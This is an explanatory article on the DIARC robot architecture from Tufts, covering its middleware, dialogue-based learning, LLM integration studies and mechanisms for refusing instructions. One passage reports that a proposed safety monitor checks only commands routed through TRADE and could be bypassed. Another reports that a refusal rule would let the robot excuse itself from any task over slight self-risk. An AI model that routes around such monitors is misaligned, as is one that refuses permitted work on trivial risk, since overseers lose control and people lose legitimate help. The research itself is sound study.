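# The DIARC robot architecture at Tufts and its ethical reasoning components

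## What DIARC is and how its middleware runs it

DIARC, short for Distributed Integrated Affect, Reflection, Cognition, is a software architecture for robots that take spoken instructions from people. Matthias Scheutz and his collaborators have developed it since the early 2000s, first at the University of Notre Dame and later at Tufts University, where the group is now the Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory. DIARC combines speech recognition, language understanding, vision, reasoning and motor control in one system. The lab has also used it to give robots explicit norms, meaning rules about what an agent must, may or must not do.

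DIARC is a cognitive architecture, a general set of mechanisms meant to serve many tasks instead of one, such as memories, a way of choosing the next step and a way of learning. Work on the classical architectures, of which Soar and ACT-R are the best known, began in the late 1970s, and much of it aimed to model human thought. DIARC grew out of the more practical problem of getting a robot to hold a conversation while it moves around a room full of people.

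### From Notre Dame to Tufts

DIARC's code is older than its name. Its original middleware was ADE, the Agent Development Environment, a software layer that starts a robot's separate programs, connects them, monitors them and carries messages between them. According to ADE's project page, the code began in 1997 as a set of Java classes for communicating with simple robots over a serial interface. Scheutz's group extended the classes at Notre Dame from 1999 and reorganised them over the following years, adding ready-made parts for vision, language, planning and reasoning. An alpha version of ADE came out in 2004 and a beta in 2006.

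The group wanted a robot that people could talk to as they talk to each other. In *First Steps toward Natural Human-Like HRI*, Scheutz, Schermerhorn and colleagues wrote that any limit on an interaction should come from human hearing, speech or movement, not from the robot's design. A robot need not follow speech at ten times normal speed, but it should cope with whatever people say in ordinary settings, including references to personal and cultural knowledge. They thought no robot would meet this standard in the foreseeable future.

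The group's robot, Rudy, had performed reasonably well in the laboratory but had several problems at the 2005 robot competition of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Crowd noise in the exhibition hall caused its speech recogniser to fail, and Rudy sometimes broke off a conversation because the software mistook unintelligible speech for silence. The leg detector, used to find people, responded to the ruffles of tablecloths. It also could not distinguish the front of a leg from the back, so Rudy at times addressed people from behind. Crashed programs did not restart automatically, and the hall's wireless network was too unreliable for remote repairs, so the team had to restart the whole system by hand.

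Rudy did better a year later. Schermerhorn, Kramer and colleagues report in *DIARC* that the robot won the technical award for language understanding and action execution at the 2006 competition. It entered only two of the seven categories because its base failed, which left it without an onboard computer or drive motors. It could still move its head and answer questions.

By 2011 the Tufts laboratory was the most prominent user of ADE, which had run on the PR2 (a two-armed research robot), the small humanoid Nao, a Segway platform and a golf cart. Spoken instruction remains central to the work. *Sous Chef?* (Scheutz, Wyss and Peterson, 2025) describes a recent application in which people teach a team of robots a fast-food assembly task through dialogue, and the robots can perform it immediately.

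### A scheme with many instances

In a 2019 chapter, *An Overview of the Distributed Integrated Cognition Affect and Reflection DIARC Architecture*, Scheutz, Williams and colleagues call DIARC an architecture scheme, which is a template for building architectures out of components. A component is a separately running program with one function, such as vision or parsing. The scheme specifies what a component must be able to do and how components exchange messages, but not which components a given robot has. A developer chooses the components and the links between them to make a particular architecture, called a DIARC instance. Only instances can be tested, so the success or failure of one of the lab's demonstrations is evidence primarily about the instance it ran.

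Soar and ACT-R are each built around a production system, a store of if-then rules that the program matches against the current contents of its working memory. Some classical architectures run on a common cycle of 50 or 100 milliseconds, and their modules typically communicate through a shared working memory, which the 2019 chapter describes as a bottleneck. DIARC has no central production system and no common cycle. Its components run in parallel, without synchronisation, each at the rate that suits its data. For instance, the vision component runs at the camera's frame rate, and the lowest-level motor commands run at the rate the hardware accepts them.

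Memory and learning are just as decentralised. Each DIARC component may keep its own short-term and long-term memory in whatever form it needs: maps of visually striking regions in the vision component, graphs of grammatical relations in the parser, logical clauses in the reasoner. ACT-R, by contrast, requires facts to be stored as "chunks" and procedures as production rules. A DIARC component may learn by reinforcement while the robot works, from data beforehand, or not at all. However, all components must communicate in logical expressions, whose format is the same across all instances.

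A fixed cycle and a fixed memory format amount to claims about how minds work, which psychologists can check against human behaviour. DIARC permits almost any component, so its design involves few such claims. Scheutz and colleagues say they never designed it as a model of human cognition, although researchers have used particular instances as one. This flexibility lets developers wrap existing software as components and even add other cognitive architectures. Scheutz, Harris and Schermerhorn (2013), in *Systematic Integration of Cognitive and Robotic Architectures*, integrated ACT-R and ICARUS into DIARC and had a wheeled Pioneer robot carry out a simple office exploration task with them. They evaluated this proof of concept qualitatively.

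### What every component must support

Beyond the message format, the scheme has four requirements for components that the classical architectures do not have. One is that every component must represent positive and negative affect, the "A" in DIARC. In the simplest case, affect is a measure of how well the component is doing. The Goal Manager, which receives and ranks the robot's goals, collects these evaluations and uses them when setting priorities.

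In the 2006 version, Schermerhorn and colleagues computed the priority of a goal as

priority = (benefit − cost) × urgency,

where urgency climbs in a straight line from a lower to an upper bound as the time allowed for the goal runs out. A minor errand can therefore go ahead of an important goal that still has plenty of time. Affect enters through the first factor. Positive affect raises the estimated worth of a goal and negative affect lowers it, so a robot that has just failed at something (it went to a desk to deliver a message, say, and found nobody there) ranks its goals on a more pessimistic estimate. Affect does not pick the next step within a task. It changes which goal wins when two of them need the same motors.

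In *First Steps*, Scheutz and colleagues summarise early evidence for the value of affect from an experiment in which 50 people directed a robot by voice to a site from which it could transmit data, with a limit of three minutes. After one minute the robot warned that its battery was low. In one condition its voice also took on a stressed tone, and participants in that condition finished faster overall. Only the voice differed between conditions, while the robot's internal states were the same. The result therefore supports audible affect as a signal to human partners, but it does not test whether affect improves the ranking of goals.

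Components must also handle an open world by working with incomplete information and accepting new items while the robot is running. An instruction may contain an unknown word for an unknown object in an unknown place, and the system has to carry on and find out more. Third, components must support introspection, which lets other parts of the system inspect their state. The Goal Manager uses this to determine which actions the current components make available, and the system as a whole can use it to detect faults.

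Finally, two or more robots must be able to share a single copy of a component. The 2019 chapter illustrates this with two Nao robots, Dempster and Shafer. Each has its own component for movement and speech output, but they share everything else: the speech recogniser, the language components, the Belief component (which stores facts and rules in logical form and draws inferences from them) and the Goal Manager.

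Suppose a person says "Dempster, tell Shafer to stand." The shared language components turn the sentence into a logical expression of what the speaker wants Dempster to do. The Belief component stores it, while Dempster's body component speaks an acknowledgement. The new belief produces a goal, tell(Dempster, Shafer, do(Shafer, stand)). The Goal Manager executes the "tell" action, which generates a subgoal, do(Shafer, stand). Since Shafer is the subgoal's actor, the Goal Manager triggers the "stand" action in Shafer's body component, and Shafer gets up. Dempster doesn't have to speak to Shafer or send it a message, because the two robots share the Goal Manager, which can create a goal for either of them.

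Information can travel the other way too. In the video for *Two Bots, One Brain* (Oosterveld, Brusatin and Scheutz, 2017), a person asks Shafer to have Dempster walk forward. Dempster starts walking but stops when it detects the edge of the table, and Shafer reports the failure. Oosterveld and colleagues ask whether anything except the body makes two robots separate agents if they share their beliefs and goals. In *Mind Readers and Mind Users*, Scheutz (2021) calls such systems hive minds and lists making them intuitive for people to instruct as one of the open challenges. If a shared Belief component crashes, both robots lose it at once, so they depend heavily on the middleware.

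### How ADE keeps the components running

In ADE, each component runs as a server that offers services to the others. One server, the registry, keeps track of the rest. When a component starts, it registers its name and type, its preferred host computers, the hardware it needs, how many connections it can support and who may use it. A program that needs a service sends the registry a user name, a password and a request. If the permissions allow it, the registry arranges the connection. The two programs then communicate directly, which keeps the registry from becoming a bottleneck.

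ADE detects failures through heartbeats, short signals that each component sends at regular intervals to the registry and to the components it works with. When the heartbeats stop, the receiver presumes that the component has crashed or the link has broken. Schermerhorn and colleagues describe a case in which the laptop running speech recognition drops off the network. The component that executes the robot's actions loses its connection, sends a command to stop the motors as a precaution, and tries to reconnect. Meanwhile, the registry looks for another computer. It rules out machines without the necessary hardware (here, a microphone), orders the rest by criteria such as processor speed or current load, and tries them in turn until one can run the component. Once speech recognition is back, the action component reconnects and switches the motors on again. Registries can also fail, so ADE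 lets several register with one another and restart any that fail.

*ADE* (Kramer and Scheutz, 2006), presented at a robotics conference in October 2006, describes a test of this machinery on a Peoplebot, a wheeled robot with an onboard computer, with two laptops mounted on it. The task was again to search for a transmission site. A person gave spoken directions, and the robot reported simulated field strength readings that only it could obtain. Partway through, the experimenters shut down the network interface of the laptop that handled speech recognition and output. They compared four cases, averaging times over ten runs with a person who already knew the task.

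| Case | Average time to finish (s) | Standard deviation (s) |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | 75.47 | 8.0 |
| Failure, spare components already running on the other laptop | 87.24 | 14.0 |
| Failure, components restarted on the other laptop | 103.19 | 26.0 |
| Failure, recovery switched off | never finished | – |

Recovery thus caused a delay of about 12 seconds with spare components and nearly 28 without them. The system spends part of this delay waiting for a missed heartbeat and the rest finding a computer and restarting the programs. The times vary widely after a failure because the robot might be facing away from its goal when it could hear again. With so few runs, the gap between the two kinds of recovery is only suggestive. The solid result is that the robot could finish the task only with recovery, because without it the robot could no longer hear its partner.

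The test covered the loss of one laptop. Kramer and Scheutz left out a failure of the onboard computer because nothing else on the robot could run the motors, so the task would have been impossible. That is close to what happened to Rudy at the competition in the same year. Middleware cannot fix a broken base by moving programs to another machine. More recent work from the lab adds task-level recovery. *A Multi-Robot Architecture Framework for Effective Robot Teammates in Mixed-Initiative Teams* (Scheutz, Oosterveld and colleagues, 2024) describes a framework that lets robots detect unexpected events, generate recovery plans and discuss the problem with human teammates. The researchers demonstrated it in a medical assembly and delivery task.

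### TRADE and the bridge to LLM agents

Most roboticists today use the Robot Operating System (ROS), which despite its name is also middleware, rather than ADE or its successor. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), who work independently of the Tufts group, call its second version, ROS 2, the de facto standard for robot software in *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware*. Scheutz (2025) agrees in *The TRADE Middleware for Advanced Robotic Architectures*, but argues that its developers have concentrated on the communication layer underneath and paid little attention to the interface with the architecture above. TRADE, the Thinking Robots Agent Development Environment, extends ADE with that interface in mind.

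Scheutz names three features of TRADE that ROS lacks. The first is system-wide locking, which reserves a resource for one process at a time across the whole system and can help coordinate several arms or robots. The second is service instrumentation, which lets developers attach extra code to a service, for example to record or check each call before and after it runs. The third is middleware service calls, which let the architecture call the middleware itself. A robot could then use information about its own software in conversation, and Scheutz gives the example of debugging and configuring the system through dialogue.

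A 2026 proposal uses these features with large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on text that can interpret and produce language. Software agents built on LLMs act through "tools", which are functions that another program offers and the model can request. A common standard for this is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which gives each tool a name, a description in ordinary language and a formal specification of its inputs. Scheutz and Krause note in *Bridging Cognitive Robotics and Generative AI Protocols* that a robot tool's description may say an object must be visible and reachable, but nothing in the protocol enforces this. A careless request may therefore move the robot's arm next to a person.

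Their remedy is to offer DIARC's actions as MCP tools. A DIARC action already has a name, typed arguments, conditions that must hold before it starts, and expected effects. The name becomes the tool's name, the arguments become its input specification, and the conditions go into the description. When the LLM requests a tool, the request goes to the Goal Manager as a goal, not directly to the motors. DIARC then checks the conditions to determine whether the robot can carry out the action, monitors the execution and returns a status.

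Scheutz and Krause implemented this part with two tools, one to pick up an object and one to find it. The find tool turned out to be necessary because DIARC's pick-up action takes an internal identifier such as "physobj_3", which a model cannot work out from the words "the bottle" alone. The tool starts a visual search and returns the identifier. They connected both tools to qwen3:8b, a small open model running on their own hardware, and report that it used them in the correct order and that DIARC's checks caught requests the robot could not execute. Their account is qualitative, with no success rates, and they do not name the robot or say whether they used a physical one.

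Scheutz and Krause also propose a design in which agents could delegate tasks to one another over TRADE in the style of Agent2Agent, a second protocol, with a monitoring program attached to every service that moves a robot. In their example, an LLM agent asks a robot to deliver a package, the monitor blocks the route because it crosses a restricted corridor near a biosafety area, and the agent asks for a new route. They say that their scenarios build on the implemented tools, but neither the delivery service nor the monitor is among the two tools they show. The monitor would also check only what passes through TRADE, so it would miss any commands an agent sent to the motors another way. They propose six measures for a future evaluation, one of which would include the share of genuinely unsafe requests that the system blocks, but they give no figures for any of them yet.

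## From a spoken instruction to an action: teaching a robot what a handle is

An LLM agent calling DIARC's pick-up tool must supply the identifier of an object the vision component has already found, whereas a person talking to a robot supplies only words, some of which the robot may not know. *Spoken Instruction-Based One-Shot Object and Action Learning in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture* (Scheutz, Krause and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that could recognise a knife but had no entry for the word "handle" in any component. A person told it to pick up the knife by the handle. The robot said "OK" and then asked, "But what is a handle?" The person answered that the orange part of the knife is the handle and repeated the instruction, and the robot picked up the knife by its orange part.

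### The path of an unknown word

Standard speech recognisers can usually detect a word outside their vocabulary, but they cannot add it while running. The lab therefore built a recogniser that compares incoming speech with stored examples. When no stored example is similar enough, it saves the new sound and gives it a label, here UT1 for "unknown token 1". The parser then receives the text "Pick up the knife by the UT1."

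The parser uses combinatory categorial grammar (CCG). In this kind of grammar, each dictionary entry states which types of phrase a word combines with, and on which side, and supplies a small function that builds part of the meaning. "The" needs a noun to its right. "By" needs a noun phrase on each side and yields a part-of relation between them. "Pick up" takes the resulting phrase and yields an action. UT1 has no entry, so the parser creates one by checking what the preceding word still needs. Since "the" needs a noun, UT1 becomes a noun whose meaning, for now, is just its label. The whole sentence comes out as

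pickUp(self, partOf(UT1, knife))

where "self" is the robot and the inner expression stands for the UT1 part of the knife.

Many instructions also require reference resolution, which means working out which object, person or place a phrase refers to. In their 2019 overview, Scheutz and colleagues describe a component that first searches things recently mentioned or attended to, which lets it resolve "it" and "that". If this fails, it searches long-term memory, computes the probability of each combination of candidates, and drops the unlikely ones. If no combination is good enough, it removes one of the unknowns from the query and tries again. For example, a robot might hear "the room across from the kitchen" when it has the kitchen in memory but no such room. The component removes the room from the query, finds the kitchen, and then creates a provisional entry for a new room.

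A sentence's form may also differ from its purpose. "Can you pick up the knife?" is a question about ability, but the speaker usually wants the knife. DIARC has rules that link a type of utterance in a given context to a probable intention. In one configuration, the system uses the first rule that matches. In another, each rule has a measure of uncertainty, the system combines all the rules that apply, and the robot asks for clarification if the result is too uncertain.

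In the handle dialogue, the Dialogue component checked for an indirect meaning, found a plain command and had the robot say "OK". This only acknowledged the instruction, because no component had yet checked whether the robot could find a handle. The command then went to the Belief component, which produced a goal for the Goal Manager. To pick something up, the robot needs grasp points, which are places to grip it, so the Goal Manager requested them for the UT1 part of the knife from the vision component.

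The vision component assembles each search from modules that advertise what they can detect, such as knives, colours or the relation "part of". No module advertised UT1, so the search failed. This made the action fail, and the Dialogue component generated a question in response. The speech synthesiser had no spelling for "handle", so the robot inserted a recording of the person saying the word into its sentence, which Scheutz and colleagues admit sounds funny.

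The system processed the answer in the same way, and the recogniser now matched "handle" to UT1. The parser produced a statement that UT1 is the orange part of the knife. Because the statement concerned something visible, another rule changed "is" to "looks like". The Belief component stored the new fact and notified the vision component, which had subscribed to all facts of that form. At the second request, the vision component combined its knife detector, colour detector and part-of check into a search for UT1. A neural network ranked possible hand positions, and the robot used one on the orange part to grip the knife.

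### What one lesson covers

The robot learned to find the handle of this knife but not what handles are in general, since most are not orange. Scheutz and colleagues point out that no single example could teach it the general concept. They also taught a second robot to squat. A person announced the lesson, had the robot raise its hands, crouch, stand up and lower its hands, and then said that this was how to do a squat. The Goal Manager stored the four moves as a new action script, which the robot ran when told to squat.

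After the lessons, both robots succeeded nearly every time they received the instruction again. Scheutz and colleagues say this measures how reliable the learned content is, not how well one-shot learning works. They see no point in testing a random sample of definitions, because the permitted sentence forms generate infinitely many, and compare such a test to checking a correct multiplication program on a few pairs of numbers. The comparison suits the logic that combines known concepts into new ones. It is less convincing for the recogniser's sound matching and the parser's guess at a word type, which are rules of thumb that could fail in a noisy room or on an unusual sentence.

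The lab has since applied teaching by dialogue to practical work. *Dialogue-Based Task Instructions and Modifications for Industrial Robots* (Scheutz, Oosterveld and colleagues, 2024) presents TRACS, an architecture for small businesses that cannot easily afford robot programmers. The fast-food demonstration in *Sous Chef?* extends the idea from one learner to several robots working with several people. Scheutz and colleagues present it as a case of mixed-initiative teamwork, in which both robots and people can take the lead.

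### How the Goal Manager carries out a goal

DIARC selects and runs taught scripts the same way as built-in actions. The Goal Manager ranks its goals by urgency, expected utility and affect, then starts a process called an Action Interpreter for the goal it takes up. The interpreter selects an action and supervises it until it finishes. The action may be a primitive, which a single component carries out directly, or a script containing primitives, other scripts, conditions and loops. The interpreter can look up an action by name or by result. For the goal of holding a cup, for instance, it looks for an action whose listed effects include holding a cup.

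The 2019 overview gives the order of the steps that follow:

1. The interpreter checks that no rule forbids the action and that the action would not lead to a forbidden state. (What a robot should do when every option is forbidden is a separate problem, which the lab addressed in its work on conflicting norms.)
2. It checks the pre-conditions, which must hold before the action starts. If one does not hold, it cancels the action and reports which one.
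3. It starts a monitor for each operating condition, which must hold throughout. A robot that has to remain standing while it dances has such a condition.
4. It runs the action. For a script, it repeats the whole procedure at every step.
5. It checks the post-conditions, which describe what success looks like. If any of them does not hold, the action counts as failed even if every motor command ran.

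The check on forbidden states can only be as good as the robot's model of what its actions do. If the description of an action leaves out a harmful side effect, the interpreter cannot check that effect against the rules.

The interpreter verifies conditions with observers, which are primitive actions that declare what they can detect, such as whether two things are touching. It waits for an observer to return an answer or time out when checking pre-conditions and post-conditions. Observers for operating conditions run alongside the action and can interrupt it. If no observer exists for a condition, the interpreter relies on the robot's stored picture of the world, which may be out of date. For example, a robot that lifts an object without looking can only assume that the object is in its hand. Observation matters even more when the robot waits for someone else to finish, because it has no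 motor commands of its own to rely on.

### Where to grip the knife when nobody says

In the handle dialogue, the person specified where to grip the knife. People usually leave this out, and the right place depends on what happens next. A person should hold a knife by the handle to cut with it, but by the blade to hand it over, so that the other person can take the handle. Both grips are always physically possible. The lab uses the term cognitive affordance for a possible action that depends on context and social norms as well as on an object's shape.

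DIARC represents such knowledge in rules of the form

f ∧ c ⇒ a, with confidence [α, β]

Here f is something the robot perceives, c is the context, and a is the action appropriate to both. The interval [α, β] lies between 0 and 1. An interval of [1, 1] means that the rule is certainly true, and [0, 1] means that the robot does not know whether it is true. An interval can distinguish ignorance from good evidence that a rule holds half the time, which a single probability of 0.5 cannot do. The percept and the context also have their own intervals, and the robot combines them using Dempster-Shafer theory. The lab's two Nao robots are named Dempster and Shafer.

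Before the Goal Manager runs an action, it sends the action and its context to the affordance component. That component finds the rules that might apply and returns the features to look for, so the vision component does not have to analyse the whole scene. After receiving the visual results, the affordance component computes an interval for each possible grip and derives a confidence score from it. The robot uses a grip only if the score exceeds a threshold. The threshold may depend on the context, so a designer could require more certainty for a knife than for a sponge.

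### Estimating success, and the charge that DIARC lacks metacognition

The robot can also use the Goal Manager's records to answer questions about its own abilities. In *Can You Do This?*, Frasca, Thielstrom and colleagues (2020) added a success probability to each action script and tested this on a Nao robot that could dance. Before the dance, a person asked the robot whether it could do it, how, and with what probability of success. The robot listed the seven moves and gave a probability of 0.9, which the researchers had set in advance. The person then started the dance, paused it, and asked about the current, previous and next steps. The robot answered correctly from a tree of steps that the Goal Manager fills in as it works. After the dance, the robot gave a probability of 0.91667. The change fits a running average in which the preset value counts as five earlier attempts: (5 × 0.9 +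 1) / 6.

When a script has no record, the system multiplies the success probabilities of its steps, assigning 0.5 to any primitive it has never tried. A script of seven untried moves would therefore start with a success estimate below 1%, however easy the moves were. Frasca and colleagues also acknowledge that the estimate ignores the surroundings, so picking up an object gets the same figure on a clear table as on a cluttered one. The estimate also doesn't change during a task, so halfway through the dance, the system would still have computed 0.9 for the whole. They suggest having the robot rehearse unfamiliar actions in a physics simulator, which would require accurate models of the objects involved.

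Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues (2026), in *Why Cognitive Robotics Matters*, write that DIARC "currently lacks explicit metacognition" and that it also lacks a formal model of its domain that would support systematic diagnosis. They make this criticism as part of their case for OntoAgent, a rival architecture they develop. By metacognition they mean that a system compares what it knows with what a plan requires before it acts. In their main scenario, a ship's mechanic asks a robot to fetch a new thermostat. The robot finds that its plan requires features of the thermostat that it does not know, so it asks the mechanic about them before searching.

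The robot in the handle dialogue accepted the instruction, began the action, and asked for help only after its visual search had failed. The delay did no harm with a knife on a table, but it could matter if a robot discovered a gap in its knowledge after a long drive or halfway through a dangerous job, so the criticism has some force here. However, DIARC does check pre-conditions before every action, which is half of what Oruganti and colleagues count as metacognition in OntoAgent. The other half is a routine that turns an unmet condition into a plan for getting the missing information. DIARC's Goal Manager instead cancels the action and reports the failure, leaving the Dialogue component to ask. The Nao also showed a form of self-knowledge in its answers before its dance, but it consulted that knowledge only because a person asked.

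Oruganti and colleagues' complaint about diagnosis is harder to dismiss. DIARC's tree of steps has a place to record why a step failed, but in 2020 the robot's assessment after a task covered only the updated probability. However, their experiment compared OntoAgent with six LLMs that replaced it in the same robotic system, and did not test DIARC. They found that the LLMs did not consistently check their own knowledge before acting, even when given OntoAgent's procedures in written English.

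### Letting a language model do the parsing

An LLM can also do a smaller job within an architecture, such as interpreting untidy speech. *On Evaluating LLM Integration into Robotic Architectures* (Sarathy, Fawn and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Can you… um please get mug, no, I mean class… on that table", in which the recogniser has misheard "glass". A hand-written grammar would need many rules to cover such sentences, but people can read those rules and trace how the system reached an interpretation, which they cannot do with an LLM.

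Sarathy and colleagues distinguish four ways to use an LLM in the system. It can act as a translator that rewrites free speech into simple sentences for the existing parser. It can also replace a single component, such as the parser, the whole language system, or everything except perception and movement. The more it replaces, the fewer guarantees remain about the system's behaviour. They compared the translator with an LLM that replaced the parser, and expected the translator to do at least as well. That result would have left little reason to give up the readable grammar.

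The researchers wrote 300 simple sentences from templates, using actions and objects that a Fetch robot running DIARC could handle. They used DIARC's own parser to get the correct interpretations. GPT-4 then rephrased the sentences to be more polite, more casual or less fluent, among other styles. This gave over 22,000 training items and a test set of 2,000. A second test set of the same size used actions and properties absent from the training data. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, with and without a list of the robot's actions and properties in the prompt.

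Nine metrics measured whether a robot could use the output. For "put the red cup on the table", the system has to recognise an instruction, choose the robot's exact name for the action, and identify what the speaker takes for granted: that there is a cup, that it is red, and that there is a table. It must also give the cup and the table the right roles, or the robot will try to put the table on the cup. The results below are percentages of test sentences for the larger model with the list in its prompt.

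| Measure | Parser, known actions | Translator, known actions | Parser, new actions | Translator, new actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output has a usable form | 99.9 | 74.2 | 100.0 | 35.1 |
| Correct intent | 99.4 | 73.6 | 95.8 | 35.0 |
| Correct action name | 97.8 | 72.7 | 22.9 | 0.0 |
| Objects in the right places | 94.3 | 70.4 | 2.8 | 0.0 |

The LLM parser did clearly better on known actions, contrary to what the researchers had expected. About a quarter of the translator's sentences did not get through DIARC's parser, but a robot can notice that and ask the person to rephrase. Among the sentences that did get through, some 95% had the objects in the right places, about the same as for the LLM parser. (Sarathy and colleagues report a lower share of correct results among parsed sentences, 50–70%, but the scores in their tables appear to count unparsed sentences as errors.) When the LLM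 parser makes a mistake, its output nearly always looks valid, so the robot has no sign that anything is wrong.

Both methods failed on new actions, which matters for an architecture designed to learn actions from instruction. Sarathy and colleagues conclude that listing the robot's actions in the prompt did not help. That is true of the average over all metrics, but for the larger LLM parser the list raised the share of correct action names from 1.7% to 22.9%. The researchers chose small models because these responded within milliseconds, whereas GPT-4 was far too slow for conversation in their preliminary trials. Llama-2, released in 2023, is several generations old, so the weak results on new actions are a poor guide to what current models can do.

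In *Integrating LLMs into the DIARC Cognitive Architecture to Resolve Past Temporal References*, Farriciello and Förster (2025) got better results from the translator approach with a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They wanted DIARC to understand references to earlier conversation. When a person tells the robot to ignore what they said a few seconds ago about the obstacle, the LLM consults the dialogue history and rewrites the sentence as "forget that the obstacle is not solid". The LLM has a list of the words in DIARC's dictionaries, and if the new sentence is invalid, it tries again, up to three times. In simulation, DIARC alone handled none of 12 short dialogues. With the LLM, it handled four according to the results table, although the text gives a rate of 50%. It handled ten when the prompt also included a sentence identifying the two robots and two people. Twelve dialogues are too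 few for a reliable rate, but the results show that a translator can extend what people can say to the robot without replacing the symbolic parser.

Sarathy and colleagues recommend a similar safeguard, "test-and-check," in which the system validates the LLM's output against logical constraints before the robot acts on it. *Precise Robot Command Understanding Using Grammar-Constrained Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system of this kind from outside the DIARC project. A Llama-3 model interprets the command, a grammar checks the result against the elements allowed for each type of action, and any error message goes back to the model for another attempt. The grammar can catch malformed commands but not well-formed ones that the speaker did not mean. It also cannot determine whether an action is possible or permitted, so Scheutz and Krause route an LLM's requests through the Goal Manager.

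Checking is harder when a neural network also controls the movement, because there may be no logical command to inspect. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) describes an attempt to recover symbolic information from inside the network. In a simulated environment, DIARC passes a person's instruction to OpenVLA, which turns camera images and language directly into arm movements. Another program reads OpenVLA's internal activations, translates them into symbolic statements about the scene, and adds these to DIARC's beliefs.

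## Refusing an instruction and giving the reason: the table edge, the mug and the knife

When the Goal Manager cancels an action, the robot needs to tell the person who gave the instruction why. It may have good reason to refuse an instruction that it is able to carry out, such as walking off a table. *Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) describes an early DIARC mechanism for deciding when to reject an instruction and what to say.

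### Five conditions for accepting an instruction

Understanding what a speaker wants is different from agreeing to do it. A robot that has recognised "Could you deliver the package?" as a request must still decide whether to accept it. Briggs and Scheutz list five felicity conditions, which must hold before a robot can properly accept an instruction:

1. Knowledge: the robot knows how to do the task.
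2. Capacity: it is physically able to do the task, both in general and at the moment.
3. Goal priority and timing: it can do the task right now.
4. Social role and obligation: its role obliges it to do the task.
5. Normative permissibility: doing the task would not violate any norm.

Earlier work on robots that give excuses had mostly covered the first few conditions, and researchers in machine ethics had studied the fifth, but Briggs and Scheutz knew of no architecture that handled them all. Few people would object to a robot that refuses because it lacks an ability. Refusals based on role or norms are more contentious. *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) defends them with examples of robots that cannot refuse on those grounds. One robot follows a stranger down the street because the stranger asked it to. Another, sent by a contractor to get one more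 plank for the floor, rips a board off the neighbour's fence.

### The Nao at the table edge

In the 2015 system, the Belief component decides whether to adopt a goal using one central rule:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

An agent α adopts the goal φ if it is obligated to achieve φ and is not permitted to refrain. The robot is obligated to do what a supervisor wants unless the goal is reserved for administrators. It is obligated to do what an administrator wants even if the goal is reserved.

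In this demonstration, the robot's permission to refrain comes from a single principle, that any agent may refrain from an unsafe goal. A goal is unsafe if it could harm any agent, including the robot itself. The rule allows the robot to refrain from unsafe actions but does not forbid them, although the robot always refrains. Because the rule does not weigh the risk of harm against the importance of the task, even a slight chance of damage to the robot would excuse it from any task.

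Before the robot answers, the Dialogue component checks that the sentence is an instruction. It also queries the Goal Manager to check that the robot has a way to carry it out, the Belief component to check that the central rule yields a goal, and the Goal Manager again to check that this goal has not already failed. The robot says "Okay" only if all four checks succeed, so "Okay" means more here than in the handle dialogue.

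Briggs and Scheutz tested the system on a small Nao robot standing on a desk. It sat down and stood up when a person told it to. The person then told it to walk forward, towards the edge. The Belief component held no facts about a hazard, so the central rule produced a goal and the Goal Manager started the action script for moving one metre. The script switched on the robot's sonar, which detected no surface ahead. The Goal Manager marked the goal as failed and stored the facts that there was no support ahead and that this was the reason for the failure. The Dialogue component looked up the reason and the robot said, "Sorry, I cannot do that as there is no support ahead."

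The person repeated the instruction. This time the robot refused without starting the script, because the Belief component now had what it needed for a chain of inferences:

- There is no support ahead, and the robot has no information that makes an exception.
- Moving one metre could therefore harm the robot, so it is unsafe.
- The robot may refrain from unsafe goals, so the central rule does not yield a goal.

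"But, it is unsafe," the robot said. The person replied, "I will catch you," and the robot accepted this. When the person gave the instruction a third time, the robot walked forward.

The safety rule allows exceptions, and the promise to catch the robot served as one. Briggs and Scheutz do not explain how the system turned the promise into an exception to that rule, or why the script succeeded on the last attempt, when the sonar would presumably have detected the same edge. The robot accepted the promise without checking whether the speaker was reliable.

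The explanations were partly hand-written. When the central rule did not yield a goal, a function in the Dialogue component searched for facts that matched cases its programmers had anticipated, such as a goal being unsafe. Briggs and Scheutz wanted a more general method. They also recorded the robot refusing to walk into an obstacle and refusing to obey a speaker without the right role, and they describe all the videos as proof of concept. They planned to evaluate the system systematically by running it on many combinations of instructions and circumstances, such as the robot being busy or having broken arms, and having online participants rate its answers.

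### Deriving the reason from the rule

Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams (2022), in *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications*, present a later version in which the robot can take its reasons directly from the rules it used. It makes four checks in order:

1. Authorization: may this speaker give the robot instructions, in general and in this context?
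2. Capability: can the robot perform the task, and is it possible now?
3. Obligation: does the robot have permission, or even an obligation, to carry out the task?
4. Normative conformity: would the task, or leaving it undone, violate a norm?

The researchers demonstrated one refusal for each check, using a Nao and a PR2. All the robots ran autonomously.

In the authorization case, a person asks the robot to hand over a mug. The speaker may generally instruct the robot, but the robot's database contains the fact that the mug belongs to someone called Ravenna. It also contains a rule about property, which in slightly simplified notation is

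belongsTo(X, Y) ∧ ¬gavePermission(Y, A, use(X)) ⇒ ¬proper(A, use(X))

The rule is that if X belongs to Y, and Y has not given A permission to use X, then it is not proper for A to use X. The mug belongs to Ravenna, and Ravenna has not given the robot permission to use it, so the robot may not use it. The "give" action has the pre-condition that using the object is proper, so the robot has to refuse. It says, "I should not give you the mug because it belongs to Ravenna ..."

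The two parts of the "because" clause are the two conditions on the left of the rule. The system finds the rule that blocked the action and puts its conditions into English, so nobody has to write a separate explanation for mugs. The reason it gives is also the actual cause of the refusal. Scheutz and colleagues contrast this with after-the-fact explanations of neural networks, which may not reflect what drove the decision. The answer is also useful because the person now knows whom to ask.

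In the normative case, the robot is holding a knife. A person tells it to raise its arms, and it does. The person then tells it to release the knife, and the following rule applies, again in simplified form:

holding(A, knife) ∧ raised(A, arms) ∧ human(Y) ∧ infront(A, Y) ⇒ possiblyHarms(release(A, knife), Y)

All four conditions hold, so releasing the knife could harm the person. A second rule classifies any action that could harm someone as unsafe, and every action has a pre-condition that it not be unsafe. The robot replies that it should not release the knife "because releasing it is unsafe."

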